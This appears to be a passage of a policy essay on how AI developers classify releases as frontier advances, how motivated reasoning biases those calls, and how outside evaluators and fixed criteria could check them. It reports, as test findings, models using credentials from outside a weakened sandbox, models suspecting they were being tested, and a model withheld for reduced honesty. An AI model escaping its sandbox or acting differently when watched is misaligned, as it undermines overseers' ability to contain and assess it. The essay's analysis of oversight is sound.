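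A waiting period would probably have applied to Opus 5.5 as well, at least if the test measured coding ability. It scored 45.5% on FrontierCode, far above the 32.4% of Fable 5.1, until then Anthropic's best general-access model. With its safeguards disabled, Opus 5.5 also rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mynavi News reports 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. The three-point lead is probably real, since it is a little over twice the standard error, but customers got Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on.

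The 5.1 models, released before either essay, are a clearer case. Anthropic wrote in the opening summary of their system card that the model "advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving". If the company used the words in the same sense in November, the 14-day rule is fairly strict, because a point release with ordinary gains in a few fields is enough to trigger it.

The release hold depends on safeguards as well as capability. Anthropic regarded Fable 5.2's safeguards as no weaker than Fable 5.1's, and the newer model's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, the company said its classifiers were not good enough for the new frontier models it was holding back. These positions are compatible if the next models are much more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article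 about the essay, cites reports from people familiar with internal debates that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far beyond anything on sale. Amodei said only that the hold began "recently", so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic released Fable 5.2 before the hold or under an exception to it.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI paused training around GPT-6 Astra, and it refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a point release, because of the model's behaviour rather than its capability. A rule triggered by frontier advances could easily miss a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, because retraining can add little ability but make a model less honest or more willing to break out of its test environment. A more capable model can also behave better. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside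 the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, the most capable of the three, in 3.1%.

Those figures need some caution, because suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the 5.2 models' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model. The figures still show that capability and behaviour can move in opposite directions. A developer that wants to catch bad behaviour has to test every update, however small, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates.

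On the day Amodei's second essay was published, OpenAI released a statement saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asking other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. It sets an ultimate limit but doesn't help in judging the next release.

Anthropic's wait does not bind Google, which kept up a faster pace. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon and said it ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

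Four releases in about five weeks are roughly 11 days apart on average. If each of those models had advanced the frontier and training had ended at similar intervals, a 14-day rule would usually have kept the newest one out of capability research until after its successor was ready. A 60-day rule would have kept out all four at the time of the last release. Google could still have sold them, since this kind of wait applies to their use in research.

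### The agreement with President Trump

Several leading companies, including Anthropic, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in 2026. Accounts of it mention no test for whether a model advances the frontier. Scripps News describes it as a commitment by the companies to police their own models. Amodei wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could check a company's claim that a model is not an advance, but only after someone had defined what counts as one.

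According to Scripps News, Amodei's November proposals went further than the accord in several ways, including mandatory testing, risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, and measures against recursive self-improvement. This suggests that a waiting period for frontier models was one of the additions. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued, InfoCom reports, that the public would be at risk if even one company went back on its voluntary commitments.

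### Objections and replies

Tech Trenches' most damaging objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the pretraining delay. No outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. An X user quoted by Freedom Bunker suggested that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint.

In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had postponed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something. The disclosure also came five weeks before the essay, so Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay. But the prospectus does not prove that the run would otherwise have been ready in November, or that security was the only reason for postponing it.

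The 14-day rule is harder to check because the public can't see whether a company follows it. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge the line between safety work and capability work, but Tech Trenches found no provision for anyone to check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. Keeping such a record would take fairly little work for a company that already monitors its computing clusters. An evaluator could compare it with the date training ended to see whether Anthropic had obeyed the rule for the models it classified as advances. To catch a wrong classification, the evaluator would also need the scores of the models Anthropic had not classified as advances.

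Critics also object that Anthropic judges its own models and decides when its safeguards are good enough. Amodei largely agrees. He wrote in the second essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he conceded in the first essay that Anthropic still chooses what its safety reports include and omit. He proposes a law that requires testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders.

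Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to that remedy because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but not how to align the officials who could block it. Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that the required tests and risk reports would have much effect, because a company could write a report that met the rules but revealed little.

Anthropic's lobbying also gives some reason for doubt. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in October, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A court would apply that test far later than it would a rule based on capability. Amodei may have changed his mind in the six weeks that followed, but he has not named a bill or a sponsor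 for the waiting period.

The last complaint is that product releases continued. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and the 5.2 models came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." That is a fair summary of the September essay, which contained no promise to stop releases. It is less useful for judging whether the pace has changed, because a company could release a better model every seven weeks whether or not it was pacing itself.

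Amodei's best evidence of restraint is the six-week delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up half of it, unless post-training made up some of the lost time. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would set a company back less relative to its American rivals, since they would have to wait too. The requirement would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind, and he wants tighter export controls to preserve that lead while American companies slow down.

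## How motivated reasoning affects the classification

Whoever decides whether a model advances the frontier usually has a stake in the answer. At Anthropic, a "yes" now keeps the new model out of capability research for two weeks. At other companies, it can require a round of safety tests or a published report. Even people who are sincere may answer "no" more often than the evidence warrants, because "no" avoids these requirements.

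### Sincere but biased

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the psychological research and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion can't simply believe it. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias lies in how they search for support. A student who wants to believe he will get good grades may remember past successes more readily than failures, and may think up reasons why his personality suits academic work. His memories may all be accurate, and he feels objective because he doesn't realise that he also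 knows enough to argue the opposite.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying because a liar does not believe what he says. It also differs from honest error, which should hurt the person who makes it about as often as it helps, and from a change of plan, in which someone decides that an old aim no longer makes sense. A motivated reasoner thinks he is still pursuing the old aim. The forum commenter who imagined Anthropic's staff telling themselves that they were "only" nudging the frontier was describing motivated reasoning, though without evidence that anyone was engaging in it.

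A convenient conclusion is not enough to show bias. According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might draw self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions fitted their existing beliefs. An engineer who has seen ten updates cause no disaster can reasonably expect the same of the eleventh, whether or not she owns shares in the company.

### Vague standards and criteria chosen late

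Kunda's account implies that motivated reasoning has more influence when a respectable case is easy to build. *Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) tested a version of this idea in two studies set in different contexts. In both, a factor that people wanted to consider but knew they should ignore influenced their judgements more when the legitimate factors were ambiguous.

The same holds for what people tell others. Schweitzer and Hsee, in *Stretching the Truth*, ran four experiments in which people had a motive to misreport uncertain information that only they held. The participants stretched their reports only about as far as the vagueness of the information allowed, rather than simply reporting whatever paid best.

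A promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier is so vague that a sincere person can argue that nearly any release smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 either keeps the promise or breaks it. If a company had instead promised to release nothing that scored more than two points above the best public model on a named index, wishful thinking could change the verdict only for models close to that line.

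People can also bias a judgement by choosing the criteria after they have seen the candidates. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to assess a man or a woman for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. The researchers described the applicant as either streetwise or well educated, and varied which description went with the man. Participants decided that a police chief needed whichever qualities the man had, although they rated him as no more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same record.

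In another of the three studies, participants had to commit to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicants' sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This result is the most useful one for people who write rules about AI releases, because a developer that has seen a new model's scores can then define the frontier by general capability, coding or research skill. Each choice is defensible, so the developer and its readers may not notice that the scores influenced it.

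### Auditors and agents

A safety team that assesses its employer's model is in much the same position as an accounting firm that audits a company. Both must judge impartially while working for someone who hopes for a particular verdict. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor.

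Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The manipulation was only a line of text, and the auditors had reasons to be on guard. The consent form had "bias" in its title, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after its audits of Enron. But the effect was modest. Both groups rejected most of the accounts, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount.

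In a further experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether people can put such a bias aside when they have a reason to. They recruited 112 people and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors.

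The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups had read the same documents and had nothing to gain from exaggerating at that stage. They knew that their role had influenced them, but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

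Some agents received a fixed fee and others a share of the gains, but this made no significant difference to their private estimates. In a third experiment, all agents received a fixed fee and some never met their clients, yet the two sides still disagreed by about $5 million. Of these agents, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right.

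If the same holds in AI companies, taking shares away from safety staff would remove one motive for bias, but the staff would still not be neutral because they would think of themselves as working for the developer. Their confidence would also be a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Do people accept gradual change more easily?

Small releases are often said to escape criticism because people get used to gradual change, but the best-known experiment on this idea is no longer reliable. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people pictures of jars holding about $10 in pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the amount. Participants could approve an estimate only by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%.

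One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14, while the other group's estimates rose by 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. A participant earned 4% of every estimate she approved, or 56 cents for an estimate of $14. A computer checked one approval in ten and fined her $5 if it was bad, an average of 50 cents per bad approval. Approving an inflated estimate of $14 therefore paid slightly better than refusing. Gino and Bazerman reported that people approved inflated estimates more readily when the inflation had been gradual, partly because they failed to notice it.

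Harvard later investigated Francesca Gino's work and found that she had committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", according to Science's *Honesty researcher committed research misconduct, according to newly unsealed Harvard report*. Gino denies this and sued the university. The papers Harvard examined did not include the penny-jar study. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, Max Bazerman states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of that study's experiments and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

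A related effect appears in people's own conduct. David Welsh and three colleagues had 73 students solve mathematics problems, mark their own work and pay themselves from an envelope. One group could earn $2.50 per correct answer in every round, another could earn nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third could earn $0.25, then $1.00, then $2.50. Hidden codes on the papers let the researchers identify who had cheated. The students whose stakes rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*.

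That experiment had 73 students in three groups and would be weak evidence on its own, but it was one of four. *Caution*, a summary from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that the four studies used three different tasks and that the effect shrank when participants were in a vigilant frame of mind.

However, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports the opposite result from four experiments on bribery. Participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came all at once than when they had first taken part in minor acts. One possible reason is that people have to justify a single large bribe only once.

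It is uncertain whether gradual change makes people more tolerant of misconduct, and releasing a slightly better model is not misconduct. A simpler explanation for why a series of small releases attracts little notice is that reviewers compare each model with the previous one, and each step is small by that comparison. A reviewer with no stake in the result would reach the same conclusion if she made the same comparison.

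### From the laboratory to a company

These experiments tested individuals for about an hour, with a few dollars at stake. In a company, many people review an important decision over weeks, and they may face lawsuits or public embarrassment if they get it wrong. Kunda reports that people who expect to justify their judgements to others think more carefully and are less prone to several common biases. On this evidence, a large organisation might judge better than a student working alone.

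Moore and colleagues note that when people answer to someone whose preferences they know, their judgements tend to shift towards those preferences. An employee who has to defend a classification to an executive with a launch date is in this position. Adding reviewers helps little if they all work for the same executive.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that professional standards do not eliminate motivated reasoning. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite an American regulator's figures on stock analysts, whose banks wanted business from the companies they rated. In 2000 the NASDAQ fell by 41%, yet 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations were to buy or hold. Some analysts may have known better, but the article argues that most professionals in such a position do not, because the pressure on them builds up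 gradually. It calls this process "moral seduction".

The direction of the bias therefore probably carries over to AI developers, but nobody can estimate its size from these studies. If a safety team leaned towards its employer as much as the auditors did, it would clear perhaps two in seven of the hardest cases, while a detached team would clear one in five. That difference could easily decide how a company classifies an incremental release, though it would rarely affect the classification of a generational jump.

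### Where bias can enter a frontier judgement

The choice of comparator leaves the most room for motivated reasoning. GPT-4.1 was an advance over GPT-4o but not over o3, and OpenAI could truthfully cite whichever comparison suited it. Kunda argues that motivated reasoning is limited by the need to make a case that would satisfy a neutral observer. That limit does little here, because a fair case can be made for several comparators.

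People can also bias the classification by choosing which benchmarks to cite. Suppose two models are equally good and a company compares them on 20 independent tests. On any one test, the new model has about a 2.3% chance of leading by more than two standard errors through luck. The chance that it does so on at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.977^20, or about 37%. A marketing team that wants to announce a record could then cite that test. The new model is equally likely to trail by that much on at least one test, and a colleague who wants to avoid extra safety work could cite that result to argue that the model doesn't advance the frontier.

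Bias can also affect how much weight people give a result. Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 above Opus 5 partly because of three runs of a protein design experiment, although Opus 5 did about as well on the automated biology tests. That may have been sound judgement, since planning a long experiment is closer to dangerous work than answering questions is. One way to check for bias is to imagine the results reversed. If Opus 5 had done better in the protein experiment and tied on the rest, would Anthropic have classified it as a frontier model because of three runs, or decided that three runs were too few?

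A company usually decides whether a model advances the frontier when the model is finished and close to launch. Deciding that it does would mean delay or more work, so the company has a reason to conclude that it doesn't. Anthropic changed its rule on which earlier models count for comparison two days before it released Opus 4.8, when it almost certainly had the model's test results. The old rule might have led to the same conclusion, and companies revise policies for many reasons, but a reader can't rule out that the results influenced the wording.

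Finally, a developer chooses whom to consult. Its own staff, paying customers, outside specialists and rivals have different knowledge and interests. Anthropic relied on its own staff for one of its most consequential judgements.

### Asking the staff

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could rule this out if a model scored below set levels on automated tests. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached those levels. According to its system card, Anthropic then turned to judgement, including a survey of 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model for programming. None of them thought it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job.

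This was not cheating, because the scores marked the point where automated tests could no longer settle the question, and a model that exceeded them was not necessarily dangerous. But the firmest evidence stopped being enough just as the judgement became close, and the evidence that replaced it was more open to interpretation.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, and the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

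The figure of zero came from a second round of questions. In the first, five of the 16 answered that the model already met the description or might soon do so. Some of their other answers fitted badly with this, such as doubts that the model could handle a week-long task. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or took a more pessimistic view of the model on reflection. The company disclosed this in the system card and expected such judgements to become more ambiguous.

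Following up on contradictory answers is reasonable, and a company that wanted to hide the five could have left them out. But a follow-up limited to people who said "yes" can only lower the number of "yes" answers. Some of the 11 who said "no" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a more senior researcher, but nobody asked them to reconsider. When the five answered again, they also knew that their employer had found their first answer surprising.

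The sample is also small. Even if the 16 staff had been chosen at random, a result of zero would be compatible with up to 17% of similar staff believing the model met the threshold (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). Taken at face value, the share was 31% in the first answers.

Heavy users of a model know things about it that no benchmark shows, such as where it loses track of a large project. Their motives may also bias their answers in either direction. An engineer may overrate the model out of pride, or may be reluctant to say that it could replace a junior colleague. A better survey would ask every respondent to clarify their answers, use an interviewer who had not seen the first answers, and include outsiders who had used the model for real research. The company would also say in advance how many "yes" answers would change its conclusion.

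Anthropic's conclusion was probably right anyway, because most of the relevant researchers at METR still leaned towards "no" when they later considered much stronger models and a revised threshold.

### Observers have motives too

Critics of a company may want to find a broken promise, and the vagueness of "advancing the frontier" also helps them. In Anthropic's case, they can choose the strictest version of what Dario Amodei reportedly said, pick a benchmark on which Claude 3 led, and treat the company's launch claims as proof. People who felt misled in 2024 also had a reason to remember what was said in 2022 as firmer than it was.

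Investors and rivals may prefer to classify a release as a leap. A shareholder gains if the market believes a new model is far ahead, and a competitor can use another company's leap to justify its own haste or to ask its backers for money. Both have reason to accept a dramatic launch claim without asking what the model was compared with. A developer's sales staff also want customers to see a leap, so departments within one company can have opposing biases.

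Sceptics of AI may hope that a new model disappoints. They could compare GPT-5 only with o3 while expecting a generational jump, or judge Mythos Preview by nearly saturated tests. AISLE, the start-up whose tests of small open models cast doubt on Mythos Preview's lead, sells security products. AISLE and Anthropic both have a commercial interest, but that doesn't make AISLE's result wrong or Mythos Preview weak.

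Some observers have reached conclusions that did not suit them. Mowshowitz declined to call Claude 3 a flagrant violation, and Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had really delayed something. Their other criticisms deserve more weight as a result, though a sophisticated partisan may also concede small points to look fair.

### Telling bias from honest disagreement

Outsiders can often observe a few features of the classification process that make bias more or less likely, although nobody can infer a motive from a single classification.

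One test for motivated reasoning is whether the company set its criterion before it had the result. Anthropic's fourfold rule existed before Claude Opus 4.1, and nothing suggests that the company adjusted it to let that model through. OpenAI, by contrast, had published no definition that would have let readers predict that GPT-4.1 would not count as a frontier model. A company can have an innocent reason for setting a criterion late, because new models sometimes have abilities that nobody thought to measure. In that case, one would expect some of the late changes to increase the company's obligations.

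A second feature is whether the company applies its criterion when doing so is against its interests. When Anthropic wrote in September that its 5.1 models advanced the frontier, the claim had no drawback for the company and probably helped sales. The same claim now brings a 14-day wait. If Anthropic still makes it about its next model with comparable gains and accepts the wait, that will be good evidence of consistency, while no longer making it about such models would give readers reason to suspect the classification.

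Companies sometimes accept a financial cost. Anthropic delayed revenue by restricting Mythos Preview, and again with its autumn hold on releases. These decisions are evidence that the company does not settle every close call in favor of profit, though the evidence is imperfect because describing a product as too dangerous to sell also advertises its power.

A third feature is whether customers and readers of safety documents learn the same thing. Anthropic did well on this with Claude 5.2, presenting it as an advance in both its advertising and the system card. It did worse with Claude 3, putting GPT-4 Turbo's stronger results in a footnote. Different statements can both be true if they answer different questions, as Anthropic's two November statements about its AI research threshold did. A company can deal with this by telling every audience what it compared the model with, as well as what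 it concluded.

With enough cases, the direction of a company's errors can indicate bias. If its close calls were unbiased and independent, each would be equally likely to fall either way, and the chance of five in a row favouring the company would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. In practice, the calls are not independent, because the same staff make them with the same methods. A team that honestly but mistakenly believes progress is slow would also err repeatedly in one direction. A long run of convenient answers is therefore a reason to bring in other judges, but only weak evidence that anyone was dishonest.

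### Fixing the criteria in advance

In their hiring experiments, Uhlmann and Cohen removed the bias by having people commit to criteria before they knew which candidate the criteria would favour. As a first remedy, a developer could likewise publish its comparator, its benchmarks, the number of attempts per task and the smallest gain that counts before training ends.

A safety team gets little of the benefit of written criteria if it writes them after seeing the new model's scores. Moore and colleagues had half their auditors make their own valuation before seeing the company's, and this made no difference. Those auditors already knew whom they worked for, and so which answer would be welcome. Similarly, Kunda reports that accountability reduced bias only when people learned, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgement.

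Hiding the model's identity also gives the same protection. Analysts could compare two sets of results labelled only A and B, without knowing which belongs to the model awaiting release. This would work for test scores and output samples, though experienced staff might recognise a model by its style.

A company that commits to fixed criteria will sometimes need to change them, because a benchmark that looked demanding in spring may be saturated by autumn, and the company may train its models towards the tests it has announced. It can keep most of the benefit of fixed criteria by applying both the old and the new criteria to the next release and publishing both results, so that readers can see whether the change affected the classification.

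### Publishing the reasoning

If a company publishes its reasons for a classification, outsiders can find mistakes, and staff who expect this should take more care. The experiments Kunda reviews support the second point. They also show that publication has limits, because a motivated reasoner already tries to build a case that would satisfy a neutral reader. Publication weeds out bad arguments, but someone who searches selectively can still build a plausible argument from true facts.

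A reader therefore needs to see not only the company's findings but also the tests it ran and left out of the report, the comparators it considered, and the views of staff who disagreed. The Opus 4.6 system card is valuable because it describes Anthropic's follow-up, which outsiders could not otherwise criticise.

Kunda describes an experiment in which people who expected to have to justify their predictions paid more attention to irrelevant details and therefore made worse predictions. A system card of several hundred pages may have a similar effect on its authors and readers if the few facts that decide the classification are scattered through it. Those facts are the comparator, the size of the gain and its margin of error, and they would fit in a short table at the front.

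### Outside judges

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how an outside judge can add scrutiny even when it agrees with a developer's conclusion. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

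METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This was partly because of examples that Anthropic left out of the published version, which gave METR a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than an outsider would have formed.

METR and Anthropic agree that the risk is low but give different grounds, and the grounds determine how long the conclusion will last. If good safeguards keep the risk low, a somewhat stronger model may be safe too. If limited capability keeps it low, every advance weakens the reason for confidence, and a company that wrongly classifies an advance as insignificant may go on relying on an argument that no longer holds. The judgement of small steps therefore matters more on METR's view than on Anthropic's.

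The review depended on unusual access. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

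These limits especially affect frontier judgements. An evaluator whose scope covers misalignment may have no mandate to say whether a release was an advance. Readers need the scores of unreleased models to check a claim about the internal frontier, but those scores are among the facts a company most wants to keep confidential. If the evaluator's opinion is delayed by a few weeks, it can appear after customers have the model and rivals have responded.

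The comparison with bank examiners also overstates how independent AI evaluators are. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas an AI developer currently invites its evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Auditing is a closer parallel. American law has required outside audits of listed companies since the 1930s, but the companies hire and pay the auditors. Moore and colleagues argued in their 2006 article that the profession responded to repeated scandals mainly by improving the appearance of independence. After Enron, for instance, Congress required the lead partner on an audit to rotate every five years but allowed the company to keep the same firm.

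Whom evaluators work for may bias them more than working in the developer's building does. In the third of the 2010 experiments, agents who chatted with their clients were not significantly more biased than agents who never met them, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference. The private estimates depended on whose agent a person was. An evaluator who regards the public as the client might therefore stay fairly independent while working inside the company, provided that the developer can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report.

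A law could provide that protection by guaranteeing access, paying evaluators from a common fund and having someone other than the developer choose them. It could also require them to state whether a release advanced the frontier, compared with which models and by how much. Evaluators have their own biases, since an organisation that studies dangerous AI becomes more important if AI is dangerous. Having two evaluators classify the same model separately, before either sees the developer's answer, would show how much the classification depends on who makes it.
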